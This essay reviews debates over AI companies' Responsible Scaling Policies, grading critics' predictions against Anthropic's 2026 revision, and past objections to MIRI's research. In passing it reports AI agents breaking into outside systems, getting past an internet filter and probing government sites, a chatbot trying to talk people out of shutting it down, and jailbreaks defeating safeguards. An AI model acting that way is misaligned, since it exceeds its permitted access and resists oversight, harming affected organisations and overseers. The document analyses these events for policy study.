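Campos called this the "white knight clause" and said it was "effectively killing commitments", because every company thinks it is one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they had to stay at the front to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version. He did not expect companies to carry out ambitious policies without government intervention, and he thought governments would probably adopt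 a weak version because they could not tell it from a strong one.

The commenter aaguirre made a shorter objection under Hubinger's post while defending a public call for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He wrote that a company that pauses until it believes its models are safe faces "the exact same competitive pressures" that make companies scale. Those pressures discourage it from pausing and then encourage it to resume as soon as it can.

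Other critics objected that the company was free to change its own policy. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote in 2026 that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. He said many people had raised this concern in 2023.

*What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue between Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, contains nearly the opposite argument. The more critical speaker, apparently Habryka, thought a company could not publish such a policy and later announce that it was going "full throttle" after all, so he expected companies "to not really commit to anything real". As evidence, he noted that Anthropic had postponed its rules for the most dangerous models.

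Critics also doubted the tests. In a comment preserved in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, Habryka argued that companies would make their models seem less dangerous until the models were powerful enough to take over. David Krueger, replying to Hubinger, pointed out that people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model, and that a model connected to other software can do things it could not do alone. Hubinger admitted that he had probably overstated how reliable the tests were.

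With this many objections, at least one was likely to prove correct. Some critics expected companies to break their promises and others expected them to avoid making any, and those two predictions cover most of the ways voluntary promises can fail.

### What the supporters replied

Hubinger answered Campos the same night. He found the post frustrating because it was mostly about whether the existing policies were sufficient, and he agreed that they were not. He thought the question was whether governments that adopted them now would find it easier or harder to pass something better later. He expected it to be easier, because AI's growing economic importance would keep creating opportunities to legislate. Campos gave this argument little weight because he expected dangerous models to arrive before governments could update their rules.

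Hubinger's reply is good evidence of the policies' weakness, because he worked for Anthropic, had helped write its policy, and was conceding the point most awkward for his employer. It is weaker evidence for his optimism about legislation, a view that suited Anthropic.

Karnofsky also considered the competition problem in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a report published before the 2026 revision. He suggested that companies include their own escape clause, allowing them to stop following their commitments if a rival that did not follow them was close to building more capable models. Without such a clause, he argued, responsible companies might fall behind while irresponsible ones rushed ahead.

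Campos, METR and Karnofsky all expected rivals to make the promise harder to keep. Campos thought an escape clause would make the promise worthless, while METR and Karnofsky thought a promise without one could be dangerous, and all three could have been right.

Some of Anthropic's defenders made the promise sound firmer than this. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. An outsider who heard these assurances had less reason to expect a retreat than someone who had read METR's suggested clause.

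### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic began its retreat before 2026. In the first version of its policy, it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold or was about to, because its own models would then add little to the risk.

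Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, presents the safeguards needed to keep risks low as recommendations for the whole industry. The news site Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Much of the policy stayed or became more detailed. Anthropic kept its existing protections against people using its models to make biological and chemical weapons. It promised a public list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models, including those it uses only internally. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. This is close to the openness METR had wanted from a company using the escape clause. Outside review of the risk reports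 became compulsory only for extremely capable models.

Anthropic has kept revising its policy. In version 3.2, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, gave four main reasons for the change in a long post on the day of the release. He wrote in his own name, and he is married to Anthropic's president, so he had a personal interest in defending the change.

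- **The next safeguards were out of reach.** Employees generally understood the old policy to require protecting the weights of more powerful models from government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect them in time without a pause, possibly of several years, or something equally drastic.
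- **Pausing alone would do little good.** Rivals would carry on, and might find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. In the political climate of early 2026, he thought, Anthropic would simply look "deluded and over-alarmist".
- **The evidence of danger was unclear.** In May 2025 Anthropic had introduced stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months and a large randomised trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.
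- **The promise distorted judgement.** Staff assessing a model knew that an unwelcome answer could oblige the company to stop.

Karnofsky said he had never expected the policies to lead to a substantial voluntary pause, and that the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

### Comparing the predictions with the retreat

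The table uses the critics' own descriptions and takes Karnofsky's account as the best available explanation of the change.

| Stated link | What had happened by October 2026 | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Campos:** a company decides that worse rivals justify carrying on | Karnofsky gave rivals' behaviour as a main reason not to promise a pause | Full |
| **Campos:** it does so through an escape clause | Anthropic rewrote the policy instead | None |
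| **Campos:** companies do not carry out ambitious policies without government intervention | Anthropic introduced demanding protections in 2025 but gave up the promise to pause | Partial |
| **aaguirre:** competition discourages a company from pausing on its own judgement | It did | Full |
| **Critics of the company's freedom to revise:** the company changes the policy before the promise binds | It did | Full |
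| **Habryka, apparently:** promises are hard to take back, so companies promise little | Anthropic promised a great deal and took it back, though it had left the hardest rules vague | Partial at most |
| **Habryka and Krueger:** tests fail to reveal a dangerous model | The tests gave unclear answers, but nobody has shown that they missed a catastrophic ability | Untested |

Campos was right about the motive but wrong about the mechanism, because Anthropic could change the whole document and so deleting the escape clause would not have saved the promise. But one of his proposed remedies suggests that he understood the underlying problem. He wanted companies to state that commitments made alone during a race were probably insufficient, and to publish separately what they thought governments should require. Version 3.0 partly does this by separating Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations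 for the industry.

Anthropic did later rewrite its policy, as critics had said it could, but the same objection applies to any voluntary policy. Companies can also rewrite their parental leave rules, and most don't abolish them. The objection is informative only if the critic also says why the company would want to change this policy, and when. The commenter aaguirre gave competition as a reason in a couple of sentences, but that worry was familiar by 2023 and METR had already written about it.

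Habryka said in 2026 that he had also predicted the timing. By his account, he had repeatedly told people, online and at events, that no AI company could withstand government-backed hackers and that Anthropic would therefore change its security rules before it had to meet them. He says Anthropic employees dismissed this and told him to defer to the company's head of security.

If he did say this before the change, it is the best of the warnings. It identifies the rule that would give way and explains why, and it matches the first of Karnofsky's reasons. But he gave this account after the outcome. He named Greenblatt as someone who could confirm it, and said that some of his warnings were in writing. A dated post would be much stronger evidence than either man's memory.

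METR's escape clause is better evidence that the retreat was foreseeable than any of the objections, because METR wanted the policies to succeed. Suppose supporters would include such a clause 60 per cent of the time if competition was a foreseeable threat to the promise, and 20 per cent of the time if it was not, to make the policy more attractive to companies. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the probability that the threat was foreseeable from 50 per cent to 75 per cent. Campos and aaguirre add less evidence than they seem to, because they were responding to METR and Hubinger and may have taken the idea from there.

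None of this shows that the critics were right about the larger danger. Campos reported that some forecasters and researchers put the chance that a model at the level for which Anthropic introduced its 2025 protections would cause human extinction at between 1 and 5 per cent a year. Even if 5 per cent was correct, the chance of surviving the 17 months from May 2025 to October 2026 was

0.95^(17/12) = 0.93

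so the absence of a catastrophe says almost nothing about whether the estimate was too high.

### Did the policies lead to regulation?

Hubinger's plan depended on governments, and here the results are mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company policies of this kind as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Karnofsky agrees that requiring companies to have such a policy is a large part of the most promising legislation. But he does not think lawmakers have come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under specific conditions.

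A commenter on his post disagreed, pointing to the code of practice under the European law, in which companies promise to continue developing a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This resembles the original idea, although the companies do much of the assessment themselves. The same commenter noted that the California and New York laws require developers to follow their own safety policies. That requirement does not commit a company to pausing if its policy contains no promise to do so.

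These laws partly bear out Campos's worry that governments would adopt a weak version. They also bear out Hubinger's claim that voluntary policies can shape legislation. Whether the bet succeeded depends on what governments would have done if companies had never offered such policies, which might have been to pass stricter laws or none.

The policies also affected what Anthropic did, though the resulting protections may have been modest. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making the company much better at stopping jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give help it should refuse. The work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without the policy. Habryka thought about ten hours' effort could still defeat the protections. Another commenter replied that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections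 did not cover at the time. Someone involved in that test then said that getting past the biological protections had taken closer to 40 hours, and that Anthropic had fixed the weakness.

### The argument in 2026

Version 3.0 set off an argument about who had been right in 2023. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, one participant told Habryka that his view of the policies had "aged better than mine" and promised to write about why. The participant still disagreed with significant parts of what Habryka was now saying, so the concession covered the policies but not Habryka's whole strategy.

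Hubinger replied that his plan had always depended on regulation. His 2023 post supports this, because government action is the second of its four steps. He said people should have less confidence in the original plan, since he now thought the policies were extremely unlikely to become regulation. He had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", but he said he had been describing the text, not claiming that it would never change.

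Habryka compared this to a website owner who assures a worried user that the site's privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic gave up a promise about the future, while shared messages cannot be taken back. But it answers Hubinger's defence, because the 2023 critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and the wording of a policy it was free to change could not settle that.

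A reply apparently written by Karnofsky said that political support for slowing AI down had fallen well short of his expectations, and that some of the original hopes for the policies now looked untenable. He thought this counted even more heavily against those who had called for an immediate pause, which would have needed more support.

Habryka answered that he had never expected much support, and that the level of support was close to what he had predicted in 2023, or perhaps slightly above it. He thought most of the AI safety field's talent and money had gone into testing models and drafting conditional commitments when it could have gone into persuading governments that progress was already too fast. He put the share at about 60 per cent, but this was an impression, and others in the discussion thought he exaggerated.

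Weak political support is evidence against both strategies, because both needed it, but it doesn't show which would have created more support. One commenter argued that Anthropic's own leaders had helped to make a pause seem unthinkable. In October 2023 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had said in a podcast that a pause "doesn't make much sense to me". If statements like this reduced support, Anthropic cannot treat the lack of support as entirely outside its control.

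### Was it obvious all along?

Some people went further and said the retreat had never been in doubt. One commenter called it "completely obvious from day one". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quotes Habryka calling the old policy "obviously unworkable". Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise.

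The 2023 dialogue suggests that the outcome was less obvious at the time. One speaker, apparently Greenblatt, gave a 60 per cent chance that within two years Anthropic would work out its tests and some specific safeguards for the more dangerous class of models, provided its models had not reached the class below by then. The critical speaker roughly agreed. Anthropic introduced protections for the lower class in May 2025, after about 19 months, so the condition probably failed and the forecast should not count as a hit or a miss. The forecast also concerned whether Anthropic would write the rules, not whether it would follow them. Still, someone who thought the whole policy was obviously hopeless would probably not have accepted 60 per cent.

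Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, claimed more credit than most. He wrote after the change that people should notice he had been right to call the policy "empty", and that they should judge his cynicism only by the final outcome. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was willing to credit him but asked where he had said it in advance.

Yudkowsky's objection can be graded as a warning only if there is a dated statement of it. Even then, calling companies' promises "empty" doesn't identify what would cause them to fail, and a fair test of his cynicism would also have to count the promises that companies keep.

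### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some of their work months after Anthropic gave up its promise. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

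Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI then announced a wider pause in September, covering all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got past an internet filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

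These events count against anyone who thought competition would stop a leading company from ever pausing on its own. They also make Karnofsky's February argument look too pessimistic, at least for the period after a public incident, when a company can cite the incident as a reason to pause. They fit the commenter aaguirre's account better, because he described pressure against pausing and in favour of resuming quickly, which is compatible with a two-week pause. The September pause is harder to reconcile with his account, since OpenAI set no end date.

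The pauses do not vindicate the original promise, which was to stop when safeguards fell behind, before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic paused six months after abandoning that promise, so the promise cannot have been the reason. Both companies were also reacting to things that had already gone wrong, which does not show that they would have stopped beforehand. Suppose a company that takes its safety policy seriously would pause after such an incident 90 per cent of the time, and a company that does not would pause 75 per cent of the time, to protect its reputation. The likelihood ratio would be 1.2, so a pause would be only weak evidence that a company takes its policy seriously.

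One episode comes closer to what METR had in mind, because a company stopped some work over what a model might be able to do. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "critical" level of risk, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. But the announcement came less than a month after the Hugging Face attack, so it is difficult to say whether OpenAI would have been as cautious without the attack.

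None of this answers the objection about rewriting, since both companies can still change their policies. A better test would be whether a company stops after finding a dangerous ability in its own testing, even though it has had no public incident and trails a rival.

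## Objections to MIRI's research programme, 2012 to 2017

Pausing work on a dangerous AI model helps only if somebody can then learn how to make it safe. MIRI had been working on that problem for years before the first scaling policy. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and at first mainly publicised the risks of AI. In 2013 it adopted its present name and switched to full-time technical research.

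### The bet

In *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, MIRI called the main part of its mathematical work "highly reliable agent design". It expected the results to matter however engineers eventually built advanced AI.

One problem MIRI studied was logical uncertainty, for example what probability a computer should give to the millionth digit of pi being 7 before it has calculated that digit. Standard probability theory has no good answer, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Another problem was how an AI could trust a more powerful successor when it could not check all of the successor's reasoning.

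MIRI's leaders believed catastrophe was very likely without progress on many such problems. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, compared the danger to the way the designers of the programming language C chose to store text in the early 1970s, a small decision that still causes security flaws.

### Karnofsky's objections

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity recommender GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why he would not recommend MIRI, as the institute is now called. He would later oversee Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

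The institute wanted to develop a theory for giving a superhuman AI "Friendly" goals, meaning goals that fit reasonably well with what people want. Karnofsky thought an AI built this way would be extremely dangerous, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if 100 brilliant people had checked the proof of its safety.

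He thought the institute had overlooked a safer alternative, which he called tool AI, and gave Google Maps as an example. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then displays the answer, while an agent carries it out. Nearly all software could run as a tool, so he thought this "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI. Such a tool might also help people work out how to make an agent safe, in which case the institute's earlier theory would add nothing.

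More generally, he thought there was an over 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He expected the institute's work to have no effect, but thought that if it had one, it would increase the risk of extinction.

Karnofsky also doubted the organisation because it had published little, had few impressive endorsements, and had lost $118,803, or 22 per cent of a year's budget, to theft.

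### What the institute replied

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post and said that its complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not yet clearly answered. In a comment he listed improvements since September 2011, including a donor database and a strategic plan. Most of the institute's outside advisers had told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. These admissions are good evidence that the organisational criticism was fair, because they embarrassed his own side. The list of improvements also shows that the repairs began before Karnofsky's post.

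Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser designated three texts, totalling 13,940 words, as that response.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to the tool AI objection that a tool would need much the same safety work as an agent. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check the claim, and programming it to give understandable explanations would raise new problems about what counts as understanding. He also denied that software normally waits for approval. Cars apply stability control and trading programs buy shares without asking, because consulting a human is often not worthwhile.

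Muehlhauser added that agents would be powerful, so people would have an incentive to build them. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Karnofsky had considered a version of this argument and answered that somebody reckless enough to release an untested agent would not bother with Friendliness theory either, so the remedy was security.

### A prediction that aged twice

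*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, an online discussion from April 2023, shows how people saw the argument when chatbots were new. One commenter called current AIs "extremely non-agentic", said both sides had been fairly wrong, and was inclined to call it a draw. Another thought AI was clearly heading towards agents, and promised to admit a serious mistake if the leading systems were still "basically autocomplete" in five years and no one had coordinated to keep them that way.

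By October 2026 the second commenter looks right. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking actions themselves, rather than displaying suggestions for a person to consider.

| Karnofsky's claim | Judged in early 2023 | Judged in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI can work as a tool | Supported by chatbots | Still supported, since people still use AI this way |
| Tools are the default | Mostly supported | Doubtful, since leading developers also build agents |
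| Programmers can leave out the step that carries out the plan | Supported, though users were already adding it | True, but easily undone |
| A tool has no reason to trick its user | Disputed, after a chatbot called Sydney tried to talk people out of shutting it down | Still disputed |

Karnofsky was largely right that the two steps can be separated, but this made tools less safe than he hoped. If an agent is a tool plus an instruction to act, anyone with access to the tool can add the instruction.

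Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* most directly explains why people would build agents rather than tools, arguing that agents would be more intelligent and more economically valuable. The essay dates from 2016, which makes it a good warning, but Gwern revises his essays, so a historian should assess an archived copy.

The date on which a prediction is judged can therefore decide who wins, as the choice of decade did in the bet between Simon and Ehrlich. The fairest date is one the text supplies. Karnofsky was describing an AI vastly better than people in every relevant way. By his account, the institute thought such an AI might arrive in 20 to 100 years, or between 2032 and 2112, so strictly, his prediction can't be settled in 2023 or 2026. A historian who can't wait should report the grade at more than one date and say what would change it, as the commenter with the five-year deadline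 did.

Whether his figure of over 90 per cent holds up depends on how his claim is read, as well as on timing. It looks sound as a claim about the institute's particular theory, because leading developers have not built their models on it, but badly wrong as a claim about whether an AI's goals would matter. His text supports the second, broader reading at least as well, since he suggested that making an AI intelligent might turn out to be the same task as making it friendly. In 2016 he wrote publicly that he had changed his mind about the importance of risks from AI.

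### Dewey's objection

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a narrower and better supported objection than Karnofsky's. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of reasoning were inadequate and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, but he doubted that highly reliable agent design would prevent those mistakes.

His main reason was that early advanced AI would probably resemble the machine learning of the time, in which engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing down how it should reason. MIRI's theories might not usefully describe such a system. He looked for cases in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped someone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, and found none. The best-known description, a theoretical agent called AIXI, had inspired some researchers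 but did not seem to have applied to real systems.

Dewey also thought that researchers had a better option, which was to train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system would not need a perfect understanding of human values, because with even a rough one, it would know that people object to being killed, and it could ask when it was unsure.

Dewey put the chance that MIRI's work would significantly help at about 20 per cent if there was little other research on alignment, and at about 10 per cent once he allowed for the alternatives. Both figures assumed that the work would reach a high level of maturity, which he was not predicting.

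Soares replied that basic theory often has general uses that nobody can tie to a particular failure. Bayes' rule had helped researchers design and understand machine-learning systems, and a good theory of logical uncertainty might do the same. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for specific applications, but it makes MIRI's claim harder to test.

### The reviewers and the grants

Dewey had an unusually thorough record of how MIRI's work had been received. Before its 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy had collected reviews of four MIRI papers from its technical advisers and eight outside academics, and Dewey and another adviser had reviewed a fifth result. Dewey had also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

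Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the clear exception of one paper on formal logic. The advisers thought the total output was roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. There was also a strong consensus that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

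That last judgement is a good conditional prediction because it specifies the circumstances in which the research would fail and a deadline, 2036. The condition has not clearly been met, but deep learning has produced all the leading systems since that judgement.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. If so, their verdict on quality was nearly worthless as evidence. The prediction was convenient for MIRI, but Soares notes in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) that Yudkowsky had written down his thoughts on research methods before the reviews. The verdict on relevance is harder to dismiss, because the advisers had the knowledge of neural networks needed to judge whether a theory fits them.

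The judges were not fully independent. Karnofsky had thanked Dario Amodei and Nick Beckstead for comments on his 2012 post. Four years later, Amodei was one of the advisers, Beckstead led the investigation, and Karnofsky helped make the decision. However, Paul Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

Suppose such advisers would reach this consensus 80 per cent of the time if the mismatch with deep learning was foreseeable, and would still do so 30 per cent of the time if it was not, because machine-learning researchers tend to favour their own methods. The likelihood ratio is then 2.7, so the consensus is moderate evidence that the mismatch was foreseeable. MIRI's own behaviour also supports this. In May 2016 it announced a second research agenda, on making systems descended from existing machine learning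 safe, so it was already taking the possibility of a mismatch seriously.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless kept paying.

| Year of award | Grant to MIRI for general support |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 |

The increase in 2017 was largely due to one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy called the reviewer an outstanding machine-learning researcher but wrote that it was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. It saw the pros and cons much as before in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, and repeated this in 2020. By then its grants covered roughly 60 per cent of MIRI's predicted budget, according to MIRI (2020). The grants are therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had dropped its objections.

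### Irrelevant, or too slow?

Suppose a company spends ten years designing an engine for airships. It could fail because everyone buys aeroplanes, which would make the engine irrelevant, or because everyone wants airships but the engine isn't ready, which would mean the work was too slow or too hard. A critic who predicted one of these failures has not predicted the other.

MIRI's own explanations are mostly about speed. In November 2018 Soares described research directions that MIRI had begun in 2017 and would mostly keep private. They included a search for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand than machine learning's. In December 2020 MIRI reported that this research had made limited progress, and Soares judged that it had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely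 to succeed in time.

The 2020 admission was about the newer directions. Anyone who quotes it as a confession about the papers Dewey assessed is confusing two programmes.

| Reason for expecting little from MIRI's research | What had happened by October 2026 | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Karnofsky:** designing safe goals is beyond even the best team | Nobody had shown how to do it, and MIRI doubted that anyone would in time | Full, so far |
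| **Karnofsky:** tools make earlier theory unnecessary | Capable chatbots came first but did not solve the problem of safe agents | Partial |
| **Karnofsky:** the organisation is not good enough | It fixed many of the faults he named, and progress was still slow | Partial at most |
| **Dewey:** the theories do not fit the systems that people build | The leading systems are neural networks, and their developers do not rely on MIRI's theories | Full, so far |
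| **Dewey:** learning from people leaves little for theory to add | Developers train models on human examples and ratings, but the models still do things their developers forbid | Partial |

Karnofsky gets little credit for foresight from the first row, because the institute agreed with him. Muehlhauser said he was glad they agreed that Friendly AI was very hard. They disagreed about what followed from that.

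Dewey's case is the reverse, because his explanation fits the systems people built, but MIRI did not give it as the main reason for changing course. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares come close to his premise, arguing that companies grow AIs instead of carefully designing them and so do not understand what they have made. They conclude that companies should stop, whereas Dewey had hoped that such systems could learn from people.

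The work may still have been both irrelevant to neural networks and too slow to provide an alternative to them. Supporters also disagreed about its purpose. Some wanted a precise theory from which to build an AI, while others only wanted researchers to be less confused, which is much harder to measure. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Rice and Manheim (2022) were still setting out the competing arguments five years after Dewey wrote.

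### Was it a good long shot?

A project that will probably fail can be worth funding. If it costs C, succeeds with probability p and would be worth V, the simplest test is whether

p × V > C

The four grants came to $14.6 million. With Dewey's 10 per cent and an illustrative one in five chance that the research would reach maturity, the chance of success was 2 per cent. The grants were then worth making if success was worth more than $730 million, which someone who thought the research might help prevent human extinction would easily accept.

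The programme's failure would also be very weak evidence about who had judged its odds correctly. If a historian thought the true chance of success was equally likely to be 2 per cent or the 10 per cent an optimist might have given, failure would raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50 to 52 per cent.

The argument becomes dangerous when p is a guess about something nobody understands, because a large enough V can justify anything. Karnofsky rejected the claim that "even an infinitesimal chance" was reason enough to donate, and noted that prominent people at the institute rejected it too. Dewey's 10 per cent was also a guess, but it was far from infinitesimal and he had given reasons for it.

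The test also leaves out what else the money could have done. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's highly reliable agent design work*, a discussion of his objection, quotes a reply from the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who argued that MIRI's research was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Suppose learning from people had a 60 per cent chance of working, and more money could raise that to 61. If MIRI's approach had a 5 per cent chance of working where the other failed, funding it would add 0.4 × 0.05, or two percentage points rather than one. If its chance in those cases was below 2.5 per cent, funding it would add less than funding the other approach.

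Dewey accepted much of this. He thought other funders were likely to neglect MIRI's work, and that MIRI could readily use more money, whereas other safety research often needed scarce staff time as well. He was "excited to support at least some" of the work and considered MIRI's existing size about right, but he was ambivalent about funding its growth. His objection therefore supports the $500,000 grant better than the $7.7 million one. To defend the larger grant, Open Philanthropy would have to show that in 2020 it still had few better uses for the money.
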